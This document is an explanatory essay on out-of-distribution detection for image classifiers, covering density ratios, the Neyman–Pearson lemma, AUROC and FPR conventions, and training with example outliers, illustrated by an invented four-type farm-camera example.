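# Bayes-optimal out-of-distribution scores and what training on example outliers estimates

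## The detection problem and training with example outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers mostly study it in image classification. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label any image as one or the other, even a photograph of an aeroplane, and the detector has to flag the aeroplane before anyone acts on the label. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) gives the example of a medical diagnosis system. If a patient has a disease absent from the training data, the system should report that it cannot identify the disease, because a confident diagnosis of a familiar one could lead to a fatal treatment.

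Many detectors learn from example outliers, which they should flag, as well as from labelled data. Researchers have proposed several losses (numerical penalties that training reduces) for using these outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that several of these losses estimate combinations of the same few quantities, although their formulas appear to have little in common.

### Classifiers and cross-entropy

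A classifier with K labels turns an input x into K real numbers, the logits f_1(x), ..., f_K(x), one for each label. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

g_y(x) = exp f_y(x) / (exp f_1(x) + ... + exp f_K(x))

An ordinary classifier predicts the label with the largest probability. Its K probabilities always sum to one, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

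For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is −log g_y(x), where y is the correct label. The loss is 0.105 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The target can also be a distribution t over labels, and the cross-entropy is then −Σ_y t_y log g_y(x).

### What counts as an outlier

The in-distribution, p_in(x), is the distribution that supplies the labelled training inputs, and p_out(x) is the distribution of inputs that the detector should flag. What belongs in p_out is partly a choice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, uses the label as the criterion, so a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as in-distribution for a dog classifier, while an image from a category outside the classifier's label set does not.

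They also propose a formal definition. A distribution is out-of-distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of its probability and essentially none of the reference distribution's. This sounds as if perfect detection should always be possible. But the definition concerns pairs of input and label, and a detector sees only the input. A photograph of a wolf and one of a husky can be nearly the same image even though the label "wolf" never occurs in the training set. So p_in and p_out may overlap, and at a given x the useful questions are about probabilities. Three quantities recur:

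- the density ratio, r(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x);
- the in-distribution posterior q(x), the probability that x is in-distribution when ordinary inputs and outliers arrive mixed together, which with equal shares is p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x));
- the label confidence m(x), the largest of the true label probabilities p(y | x, in), given that x is in-distribution.

With equal shares, q = r / (1 + r), so q and r can each be computed from the other. The label confidence is different because it concerns which known label is right, not whether the input is in-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes many detection failures to confusing these two kinds of uncertainty.

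### Four inputs

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. A classifier labels photographs from a farm camera as cat, dog, horse or sheep, so K = 4. Half of the inputs are ordinary and half are outliers, and there are only four types of input.

| Input | p_in | p_out | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
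| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A might be a crisp picture of one animal. B might be a shape in fog. It almost certainly came from the farm camera, but its m is 0.25, the lowest value four labels allow, so all four labels are equally likely. C looks like a dog but is more often a wolf. If the picture came from the ordinary data, "dog" would be right nine times in ten, but r(C) is only 0.15 / 0.33, about 0.45, and q(C) is about 0.31. D might be an empty field, where the few ordinary cases contain an animal that is hard to see in the grass.

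B and C are the troublesome inputs, because label confidence and the density ratio pull them in opposite directions.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector consists of a score s(x), where higher values indicate in-distribution inputs, and a threshold τ. It accepts x when s(x) ≥ τ and flags x otherwise. The standard baseline, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), uses the classifier's largest softmax probability as the score. The probability itself can be badly misleading. It averaged 91% when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well because real digits tended to get even higher values.

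Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because one that accepts every input is nearly always right when outliers are rare. Most papers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counting as one half. The AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

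If the score in the farm example is m itself, the types rank A, C, D, B from highest to lowest. An ordinary input of type A ranks above outliers of types B, C and D and ties with those of type A. Counting ties as half, it outranks a random outlier with probability 0.95 + 0.05/2 = 0.975. The same calculation gives 0.785 for C, 0.32 for D and 0.01 for B. Averaging these with the weights in p_in gives an AUROC of about 0.624. This is only slightly better than chance, mainly because type B, which makes up 30% of ordinary inputs, ranks last.

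The other common metric, the false positive rate (FPR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), uses a single threshold, the highest one that still accepts at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. The metric is the share of outliers accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. Types A, C and D make up only 70% of in-distribution inputs, so a detector that uses m must lower its threshold to 0.25 to reach 95%. It then accepts every input, and its FPR is 100%.

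Papers disagree about which class is "positive", and the choice changes the metric. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the metric just described. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the farm example, a detector that uses m catches 95% of outliers by flagging B, C and D, which also flags half of all ordinary inputs. Its FPR is therefore 100% under the first convention and 50% under the second. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) warns that, for this reason, figures published under the same name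 are sometimes different metrics.

The AUROC does not have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, swapping the classes and negating the score leaves it unchanged. Doing only one of the two changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. Something like this may explain a discrepancy in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), a study of classifiers for apple-leaf disease. For the softmax score on flower photographs, the results table gives an AUROC of 0.415 and the discussion gives 0.58, which add up to nearly 1.

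Both metrics depend only on how a score orders the inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. A strictly increasing function preserves the order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the converse, suppose p_in puts all its probability on one input and p_out puts all of its probability on another. The AUROC is then 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how the score orders those two inputs, so two scores that have the same AUROC for every such pair must order all inputs the same way. Such scores are called ranking equivalent, and they also have the same FPR at every TPR. The density ratio r and the posterior q are ranking equivalent.

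### Training with example outliers

Training a classifier only on in-distribution data doesn't specifically train it to be uncertain about other inputs. Li and colleagues point out that it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate the two animals. The obvious remedy is to include some outliers in training, and there are four main ways to do this.

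- *Outlier exposure*, from Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a K-label classifier to predict the correct labels on ordinary data and equal probabilities, 1/K each, on training outliers.
- A *binary discriminator* ignores the labels and learns to tell the two datasets apart.
- The *background class*, a recipe that Bitterwolf and colleagues take from Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, gives all training outliers an extra label, K+1.
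- The *energy loss* of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, adds a penalty that pushes a classifier's energy, −log Σ_y exp f_y(x), down on ordinary inputs and up on training outliers.

Outlier exposure can greatly improve detection. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to fine-tune a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and raised its average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on outliers from datasets the network had not seen. They also trained a house-number classifier with natural images from the web as outliers, and the resulting detector could pick out emojis and street-view letters.

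The evaluation depends on keeping training outliers separate from test outliers, because in deployment nobody knows in advance which outliers will turn up. Zhang and colleagues require the two sets to share no categories. They criticise the first version of their own benchmark for letting the categories overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

Li and colleagues doubt that outlier exposure fixes the underlying mismatch at all. We need to know what each loss estimates to judge that claim or to choose between the training methods. A model can be trained to give equal class probabilities on outliers, to classify whether an input is an outlier, to assign outliers an extra label, or to satisfy a margin on the energy. These four methods could all estimate the same quantity, or they could estimate different ones.

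### Minimising the loss at each input

The way to find out is to compute the population optimum: the output that minimises the loss given unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Another name for it is the Bayes-optimal solution. With unlimited data, the average loss over the two datasets becomes an expectation, and one can write it as a sum over inputs:

expected loss = Σ_x [ p_in(x) · L_in(x) + λ · p_out(x) · L_out(x) ]

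Here L_in(x) is the loss at x when x is an ordinary input, averaged over the labels x might have; L_out(x) is the loss at x when x is an outlier; and λ is the weight on the outlier part. (For continuous inputs such as images, the sum is an integral.) An unrestricted model can choose its output at one input without affecting its output at any other, so we can minimize the whole sum by minimizing the bracket at each x separately. Each of these smaller problems involves only K numbers, or sometimes just one.

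The ordinary classifier, with no outlier term, shows how this goes. Write p_y for the true label probability p(y | x, in). The bracket at x is −p_in(x) Σ_y p_y log g_y, and the network is free to pick any probabilities g_1, ..., g_K that sum to one. Compare an arbitrary choice with the choice g = p. The extra cost is

p_in(x) Σ_y p_y log(p_y / g_y)

Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, the sum Σ_y p_y log(g_y / p_y) is at most Σ_y (g_y − p_y), which is at most zero. The extra loss is minus the first sum, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when g = p. At input B the true probabilities are 0.25 each, and predicting them exactly gives an average loss of log 4, about 1.39, per ordinary example. A network that put 0.7 on "dog" and 0.1 on each of the others would have an average loss of about 1.82.

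So the population optimum of an ordinary classifier is the true label distribution, and its largest softmax probability estimates m(x). The factor p_in(x) scales the whole bracket, so as long as it is positive it does not affect where the minimum lies. The ideal classifier's probabilities therefore do not directly indicate how common an input is, which is why a detector that uses them does so poorly on B. Where p_in(x) is zero, the bracket contributes nothing to the loss, so every output is equally good.

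With an outlier term, the bracket has two parts, weighted by p_in(x) and λ p_out(x), and the best output is generally a compromise that depends on the ratio of these weights. This is how the density ratio, the best possible score when the outliers are known, enters a classifier's output. The loss determines how it combines with the label probabilities.

The p_out in the formula is the distribution of *training* outliers, so the optimum by itself gives no guarantee about other outliers. The calculation also doesn't cover models too restricted to represent the optimum, or finite data, where a network trains on most images once and has to interpolate between them. Bitterwolf and colleagues call their results asymptotic, and caution that convergence can be infinitely slow and that each method may have its own biases.

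Optimisation can also fail. When Shah trained the apple-leaf classifier with outlier exposure, combining a high weight on the outlier term with a high learning rate made the network predict nearly equal class probabilities even on leaf images. The training outliers were general web-style images that presumably overlap very little with apple leaves, so the population optimum of this loss should have left the leaf predictions almost unchanged. Shah got stable training only by starting from an already trained classifier, lowering the learning rate and letting the classification loss settle first.

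## The density ratio as the best score when the outliers are known

If we know both p_in and p_out, detection is a choice between two known distributions, and the solution from statistics is to rank inputs by the density ratio r(x). According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the basic theory has barely changed since the 1950s. Engineers developed much of it for wartime radar, which is where the "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic" comes from.

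### The mixture and the posterior

A deployed detector receives a single stream of inputs, and nobody marks which ones are outliers. Write p(in) for the share of ordinary inputs in the stream and p(out) = 1 − p(in) for the share of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues model the stream as a mixture:

p(x) = p(in) p_in(x) + p(out) p_out(x)

The first term is how often x turns up as an ordinary input, and the second is how often it turns up as an outlier. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular x is ordinary, which is the first term divided by the total:

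q(x) = p(in) p_in(x) / [p(in) p_in(x) + p(out) p_out(x)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(in) p_out(x) gives a more useful form:

q(x) = r(x) / [r(x) + p(out)/p(in)]

The value of q depends on the input only through r(x) and on the outlier share only through the odds p(out)/p(in). Here are the four types of farm photograph again, with three different outlier shares.

| Input | r | q, 50% outliers | q, 10% outliers | q, 1% outliers |
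|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear) | 10 | 0.909 | 0.989 | 0.9990 |
| B (ordinary but ambiguous) | 15 | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.9993 |
| C (outlier resembling a known class) | 0.455 | 0.313 | 0.804 | 0.9783 |
| D (plain outlier) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.429 | 0.8919 |

The probabilities change a lot with the share of outliers in the stream, but the order is B, A, C, D in every column. When half of the stream consists of outliers, a picture of an empty field (D) is almost certainly an outlier. When outliers make up 1% of the stream, the same picture is ordinary with probability 0.89, because there are so many ordinary photographs that the few empty-looking ones still outnumber the empty-looking outliers.

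If p_out(x) is zero and p_in(x) is not, r(x) is infinite and q(x) is 1. If both are zero, q(x) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to choose a training outlier distribution that covers the whole input space, so that the score is defined for any input the detector might receive.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A detector can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it flags an ordinary input, and a miss, when it accepts an outlier. It could avoid all misses by flagging everything, so the goal is to catch as many outliers as possible at a given false-alarm rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 how to do this for statistical tests in general. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the result for out-of-distribution detection, which is that thresholding the ratio of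 the two densities catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-alarm rate. Their ratio has p_out in the numerator, so it equals 1/r, and flagging its high values gives the same detector as flagging low values of r, as this account does.

Intuitively, the lemma holds because a detector with a limited false-alarm rate catches the most outliers by first flagging the inputs that yield the most outliers per false alarm. Flagging an input x adds p_in(x) to the false-alarm rate and p_out(x) to the fraction of outliers caught, so these are the inputs with the lowest r. In the farm example, flagging D catches 60% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Flagging C catches another 33% of outliers and wrongly flags another 15% of ordinary inputs. The remaining inputs yield far fewer outliers per false alarm: A catches 5% of outliers but wrongly flags 50% of ordinary inputs,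 and B catches 2% but wrongly flags 30%. A detector that uses label confidence m flags B first, even though B yields the fewest outliers per false alarm.

The proof makes this precise. Let a(x) be the probability that a detector flags x, which allows it to toss a coin at some inputs. Its false-alarm rate is FA(a) = Σ_x p_in(x) a(x), and the share of outliers it catches is Σ_x p_out(x) a(x), which we can call CAUGHT(a). Let a* be the detector that flags x when r(x) < τ and accepts it when r(x) > τ, for some positive threshold τ, and that tosses a coin when r(x) = τ. Now take any other detector a whose false-alarm rate is no higher than that of a*, and consider the sum

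Σ_x [a*(x) − a(x)] · [τ p_out(x) − p_in(x)]

No term in it is negative. Where r(x) < τ, the second bracket is positive, and the first is at least zero because a*(x) = 1. Where r(x) > τ, the second bracket is negative, and the first is at most zero because a*(x) = 0. Where r(x) = τ, the second bracket is zero. So the whole sum is at least zero, and rearranging it gives

τ · [CAUGHT(a*) − CAUGHT(a)] ≥ FA(a*) − FA(a) ≥ 0

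Since τ is positive, a* catches at least as many outliers as a does. The proof holds for any rule a, including one based on the classifier's labels.

The coin toss mostly doesn't matter for photographs, since two images will rarely have exactly the same ratio, and the textbook version avoids it by assuming continuous densities. With only four types of input, though, leaving it out produces an apparent counterexample. Suppose we want to catch 95% of outliers. Flagging D and C catches only 93%, so a fixed threshold on r has to flag all of A as well, which raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 70%. A detector that uses m catches 95% with a false-alarm rate of 50%, so it seems to beat the optimal score. But the lemma compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate. At 50%, the ratio detector can flag D, C and six in ten of the A's, which catches 96% of outliers. If 95% is enough, it can flag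 four in ten of the A's and lower the false-alarm rate to 40%.

### Why the ratio also maximises AUROC

Because r catches the most outliers at every false-alarm rate, it also accepts the fewest outliers for any given share of ordinary inputs accepted. Its ROC curve therefore lies on or above that of every other score. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the lemma to prove this for the posterior. It follows that r also has the highest possible area under the curve (AUROC).

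Having the highest ROC curve everywhere is a stronger property than having the largest area under it. Two curves can cross, and then neither score is better at every threshold. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives an example of two curves with equal area where, with at most 10% false alarms, one test detects up to 80% of its targets and the other only 50%. When the outlier distribution is known, the density ratio avoids this trade-off because no other score's curve rises above its own.

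There is also a direct argument for AUROC that doesn't need thresholds, because AUROC is a probability about pairs of inputs. Take two different inputs, x and x'. They can come up together in two ways: x as the ordinary input and x' as the outlier, with probability p_in(x) p_out(x'), or the other way round, with probability p_in(x') p_out(x). A score that puts x on top is right in the first case and wrong in the second. So it should put x on top whenever

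p_in(x) p_out(x') > p_in(x') p_out(x)

which is the same as r(x) > r(x'). Ranking by r makes the better choice for every pair simultaneously, so no other score can do better overall.

For A and B in the farm example, the two products are 0.010 for ranking A higher and 0.015 for ranking B higher, so ordering this pair correctly adds only 0.005 to the AUROC. Ranking B below C, as m does, loses 0.096, and ranking it below D loses 0.179. Adding up the best choice for every pair, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of 0.904 for the density ratio. m had an AUROC of 0.624, and the whole difference comes from the position of B. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, the ratio detector accepts 40% of outliers, while m accepts all of them.

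The highest AUROC that any score can have on these two distributions is 0.904, rather than 1, because they overlap. More training data or a larger network would not raise this limit, because the calculation assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions.

Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) show in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* that a score attains the maximum AUROC if and only if it ranks x above x' whenever the posterior q is higher at x. The score can order inputs with equal posteriors in any way, so very different scores can be optimal when the problem is easy. For example, if ordinary inputs and outliers never overlap, q is 1 on all of the ordinary inputs and 0 on all of the outliers. Any score that puts every ordinary input above every outlier then has an AUROC of 1, however it orders the inputs within each group.

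The shape of an ROC curve can also show that a score is suboptimal. The density ratio's curve is always concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. This follows from the lemma. If we choose at random between two detectors that threshold r at different points, the resulting error rates lie on the straight line between theirs, and a threshold on r does at least as well. So if a score's curve has a dent larger than those a finite test set produces, the score ranks some inputs in the wrong order. The label confidence m has an obvious dent in the farm example. Its first step, flagging B, raises the false-alarm rate to 30% but catches only 2% of outliers, while flagging 30% of inputs at random would catch 30% of outliers.

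### Scores that rank alike

Any score that is ranking equivalent to r does equally well on both metrics. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that only such scores match r's performance for all pairs of distributions.

The earlier argument for the theorem showed that two such scores, s and t, order all inputs the same way, ties included, but it did not construct the strictly increasing function φ for which t = φ(s). For each value v that s takes, pick any input x with s(x) = v, and let φ(v) = t(x). It doesn't matter which input we pick, because inputs that tie under s also tie under t. The function φ is strictly increasing because a higher value of s always goes with a higher value of t.

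Two scores are equivalent only if they order all pairs of inputs the same way. Scores can have the same AUROC on one benchmark and still order inputs quite differently, as the textbook's two curves of equal area show, so equal results on a test set are weak evidence that two methods compute equivalent scores.

Doubling a score or passing it through a sigmoid (an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1) gives an equivalent score, to take two examples from Bitterwolf and colleagues. So does taking the logarithm of a positive one, which makes log r equivalent to r. For the posterior, the function is

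φ(r) = r / [r + p(out)/p(in)]

This is strictly increasing in r for every outlier share strictly between 0 and 1, with φ(∞) = 1. So r, log r and q are all ranking equivalent, whatever the share, which is why the order stayed the same in every column of the table. On the log-odds scale the relationship is even simpler:

log [q(x) / (1 − q(x))] = log r(x) + log [p(in) / p(out)]

Changing the outlier share adds the same constant to the log-odds that an input is an outlier, whatever the input. Lukasik and colleagues note that neither AUROC nor the score that maximises it depends on the share. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) accordingly identifies the most accurate scoring rules as the increasing transforms of the likelihood ratio.

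Sometimes we can compute a score in this family without estimating the densities. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, an instrument reads either noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, or the same noise plus a signal of strength s, which shifts the mean to s. With the density for signal plus noise in the numerator, the logarithm of the density ratio is sx − s²/2, where x is the reading. For positive s this increases with x, so x itself is an optimal score, and we can use it without knowing how strong the signal is.

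### Setting the threshold

The ranking doesn't say where to draw the line. That depends on how common outliers are and how much each error costs. Let c_FA be the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Accepting x has an expected cost of c_miss · (1 − q(x)), and flagging it has an expected cost of c_FA · q(x). Accepting is at least as cheap when

q(x) ≥ c_miss / (c_miss + c_FA)

or, in terms of the density ratio,

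r(x) ≥ [c_miss · p(out)] / [c_FA · p(in)]

Paplhám and colleagues give a threshold that depends only on the costs, c_1/c_2 for their inverted ratio. This is consistent with a threshold that also includes the outlier share, because their costs multiply the two error rates directly and so already include that share.

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, and outliers are as common as ordinary inputs, the threshold on r is 1. The farm detector then accepts A and B and flags C and D. It flags 20% of ordinary inputs and accepts 7% of outliers, so it is wrong 13.5% of the time, and no detector is wrong less often. If only 1% of inputs are outliers and the two errors are still equally bad, the threshold drops to 1/99. Even D has a ratio above that, so the best policy is to flag nothing and be wrong 1% of the time. Flagging D is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 8.25 times as bad as a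 false alarm, and flagging C only if it is more than 45 times as bad.

When detecting a rare signal matters enough, weaker evidence can justify raising the alarm. In one version of the textbook's signal problem, the signal is present one time in a million, a false alarm loses 100, and a correct detection gains 1,000,000. If the two errors were equally bad, the evidence would have to favour the signal by about a million to one to justify an alarm, but with these payoffs about a hundred to one is enough.

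The share of outliers also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. The detector that flags C and D catches 93% of outliers with 20% false alarms whatever that share is, because each rate is computed within one group. If half of the inputs are outliers, about 82% of its flags are correct. If 1% are, fewer than 5% are correct, and someone checking the flagged pictures would look through more than twenty for each real outlier. AUROC is 0.904 in both cases, so a detector can look good on a benchmark that reports only AUROC even when nearly all of its flags would be false in use.

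### Optimal for detection, with these outliers

Paplhám and colleagues stress that the density ratio depends only on the two input densities, and not on the label distribution p(y | x, in) or the classifier's loss. In the farm example, B has the highest ratio of the four types, so the optimal detector accepts it ahead of the other three. Yet all four labels are equally likely at B, so whichever animal the classifier names, it will be wrong three times out of four. Accepting B is still the correct decision for a detector, because B is an ordinary farm photograph. Avoiding wrong labels as well requires a different objective, for which the lemma offers no guarantee.

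The guarantee also applies to only one p_out. Different outliers have a different density ratio, and the order B, A, C, D may be a poor ranking for them. Even for a fixed p_out, a practitioner normally has samples from the two distributions but no formula for either. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that writing down a density over photographs of cats looks no easier than recognising cats. But any increasing function of r gives the optimal ranking, and a classifier can learn one such function, q, from the samples without modelling either density.

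## Why no score is best until the outliers are specified

The density ratio is the best score once we know p_out, but ordinary data don't determine p_out. A farm camera would collect the same labelled photographs whether the later outliers were wolves or smears of mud on the lens, and the best ranking of inputs may differ between the two cases.

The argument that detection is ill-posed without an assumption about outliers has three premises. First, the best score depends on p_out, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Second, the in-distribution doesn't determine p_out, since any outliers could follow the same training set. Third, for any detector, outliers could fall in the region it accepts. The first two premises imply that no score is best for all outliers, and the third implies that none is even decent for all of them.

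The third holds because, for any score without ties, the outliers could follow the same distribution as the 5% of ordinary inputs that the score ranks highest. An ordinary input outside this top 5% would then always rank below an outlier, and one inside it would rank above an outlier half the time, so the AUROC would be 0.05/2 = 0.025.

The farm example shows a less extreme case. If every outlier is of type B, the order B, A, C, D has an AUROC of 0.15, although it was the best possible order for the original outliers. The label confidence m ranks B last, so its AUROC is now 0.85, the highest any score can achieve.

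Someone who knew that the outliers ranked highest could flag high scores instead. But *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) shows that changing the rule doesn't always help. Suppose type A covers equal numbers of day and night pictures, all with the same score. If the outliers have the same mix of types as ordinary inputs, but their type A pictures are all from the night, their scores have exactly the same distribution as those of ordinary inputs. Any rule based on the score, however complicated, then flags the same share of both groups, so it does no better than guessing.

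They prove that such outliers exist for every score, including one computed from perfect knowledge of p_in. The only condition is that the score doesn't fully determine the input, and a single number practically never does for a photograph. One of their examples uses pairs of independent standard normal numbers. The density of a pair depends only on its distance from the origin. To make an outlier, draw a pair and flip the sign of the second number if the two signs differ. The distance stays the same, so the exact density has an AUROC of 0.5. But the outliers never have opposite signs, while half of the ordinary pairs do. The density ratio is infinite for those pairs and 1/2 for the rest, so its AUROC is 0.75.

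This result is about guarantees, and it doesn't show that the troublesome outliers will occur in practice. The ones in this example are peculiar because each looks like an ordinary pair.

Still, the ranking of real detectors seems to depend heavily on the data. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared three well-known methods, including the softmax baseline, on 16 pairs of ordinary and outlying datasets and found none inherently better than the others. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) compared nine methods in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ASH, which reshapes a network's internal activations, had the highest AUROC (93.9%) for a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photographs with very different images as outliers, but the lowest (78.5%) in the corresponding test for CIFAR-10. Järve and colleagues also cite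 a theorem that ordinary data alone are not enough to learn a detector that works for all outliers.

### Outliers as improbable inputs

One could reply that an outlier is just an input that is improbable under p_in. Under that definition, p_in alone determines the best score, which is p_in(x). Christopher Bishop proposed flagging low-density inputs in 1994, and the idea remains intuitive.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accept this as a way of finding outliers in the statistician's sense, meaning extreme observations. They object that out-of-distribution detection is a different task, in which the inputs to flag come from some other distribution, and that distribution may produce nothing extreme at all. In their example, ordinary inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the others are normal with mean 0 and a much smaller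 variance ε². The average log density under p_in is

−½ log 2π − ½ for ordinary inputs, and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for the others.

With ε = 0.1, these are about −1.42 and −0.92. The outliers cluster around zero, where p_in is highest, so they tend to have higher density than the in-distribution data, and the density has an AUROC of about 0.06. The density ratio rises with distance from zero, so it ranks the inputs in the opposite order and has an AUROC of about 0.94.

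A region can also have high density but contain almost no data. In many dimensions, nearly all samples from a normal distribution lie in a thin shell far from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, the shell has a radius of about 55 standard deviations. A sample near the centre would be extremely unlikely, but a density threshold would accept it before any other. Zhang and Wischik conclude that "lack of samples" and "low density" are different properties.

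So when is density the right score? If the outliers are uniform, p_out(x) is some constant c, and

r(x) = p_in(x) / c

which ranks inputs exactly as p_in does. Bitterwolf and colleagues put the same point in terms of a discriminator. The posterior q ranks inputs as r does, so ranking by density is equivalent to ranking by the output of an ideal discriminator trained to tell the ordinary data from uniform noise. An image drawn uniformly from all possible images is almost certain to look like television static. They think it unreasonable to expect a discriminator trained on static to say much about photographs of unfamiliar objects.

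Järve and colleagues derive a more general condition than uniformity, which is that the ratio must be an increasing function of p_in(x). Outliers whose density is proportional to the square root of p_in also meet this condition. The narrow normal distribution above fails because its density rises faster than p_in towards the centre.

In the farm example, density orders the types A, B, C, D, which differs from the best order only in the top two places. Density's AUROC is 0.899, and the maximum is 0.904. It does this well without using p_out because these particular outliers mostly fall where ordinary inputs are rare. If the four types were equally common among outliers, density would be the best score, with an AUROC of 0.6875, compared with 0.6375 for the order B, A, C, D.

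### Density depends on the coordinates

We could adopt the uniform assumption as a neutral default. But what counts as uniform depends on how we choose to measure the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make this point with the formula for changing variables. If y = f(x) is an invertible transformation of a single number x, the density of y is

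p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The density rises where f pushes points closer together and falls where f spreads them apart. With several variables, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian determinant) replaces f′.

Suppose x is a brightness reading between 0 and 1, with p_in(x) = 2x, so brighter readings are more common. If a different camera records y = x², we divide p_in(x) by the derivative 2x to get the density of y, which is 1 everywhere, so a density score can no longer distinguish between any two readings. If the camera records y = x³, the density is 2x / 3x² = 2/(3x), which falls as x rises, so the readings that used to look most ordinary now look most suspicious. All three recordings contain the same information, since anyone can recover x from x² or x³.

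The ratio behaves differently. Let the outliers be uniform in x, and compare a reading of 0.5 with one of 0.9:

| Recorded value | p_in at 0.5 and 0.9 | p_out at 0.5 and 0.9 | r at 0.5 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.00, 1.80 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0, 1.8 |
| x² | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.56 | 1.0, 1.8 |
| x³ | 1.33, 0.74 | 1.33, 0.41 | 1.0, 1.8 |

Both densities change by the same factor 1/|f′(x)|, which cancels in the ratio. As the p_out column shows, outliers uniform in x are not uniform in x² or x³, so using density as the score assumes a different outlier distribution in each coordinate.

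Le Lan and Dinh go on to show that the choice of coordinates can produce practically any ranking. For a positive continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and a p_in that is positive throughout a convex region, there is an invertible transformation under which the density of the ordinary data equals s(x). In one dimension the transformation is

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p_in(t) / s(t) dt

The derivative of f is p_in(x)/s(x), so dividing p_in(x) by that derivative gives s(x). In the brightness example, choosing s(x) = 2/(3x) recovers f(x) = x³. With several variables, transforming one of them is enough.

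They prove that fixing the overall shape of the data, for instance by mapping everything to a standard normal distribution, doesn't avoid this either in two or more dimensions. For any two points, such as an ordinary input and an outlier, some transformation swaps their densities and leaves the whole distribution unchanged.

As a remedy, they propose the principle that, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model, whether an input counts as an outlier should not depend on how we represent it. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when we save it in another file format, and they argue that whether it is an outlier should not change either. Density ratios satisfy this principle, but density scores do not.

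Digital images are discrete, so each possible image has a probability that doesn't change when the images are relabelled. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their proof doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs, but they point out that somebody still has to decide which inputs count as distinct. Even for a fixed file format, ranking images by probability amounts to assuming that all possible images are equally likely as outliers, so a typical outlier would again look like television static.

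### What generative models did

Nobody knows p_in for images, so a density detector needs a model of it. Deep generative models learn to produce new images like the training data, and several kinds can also compute a likelihood, the density the model assigns to a given image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether these likelihoods are lower for unfamiliar images.

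A model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN than to new CIFAR-10 images. In bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood, the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number had a likelihood about 2^3300 times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (2.96 for clothing, 1.83 for digits).

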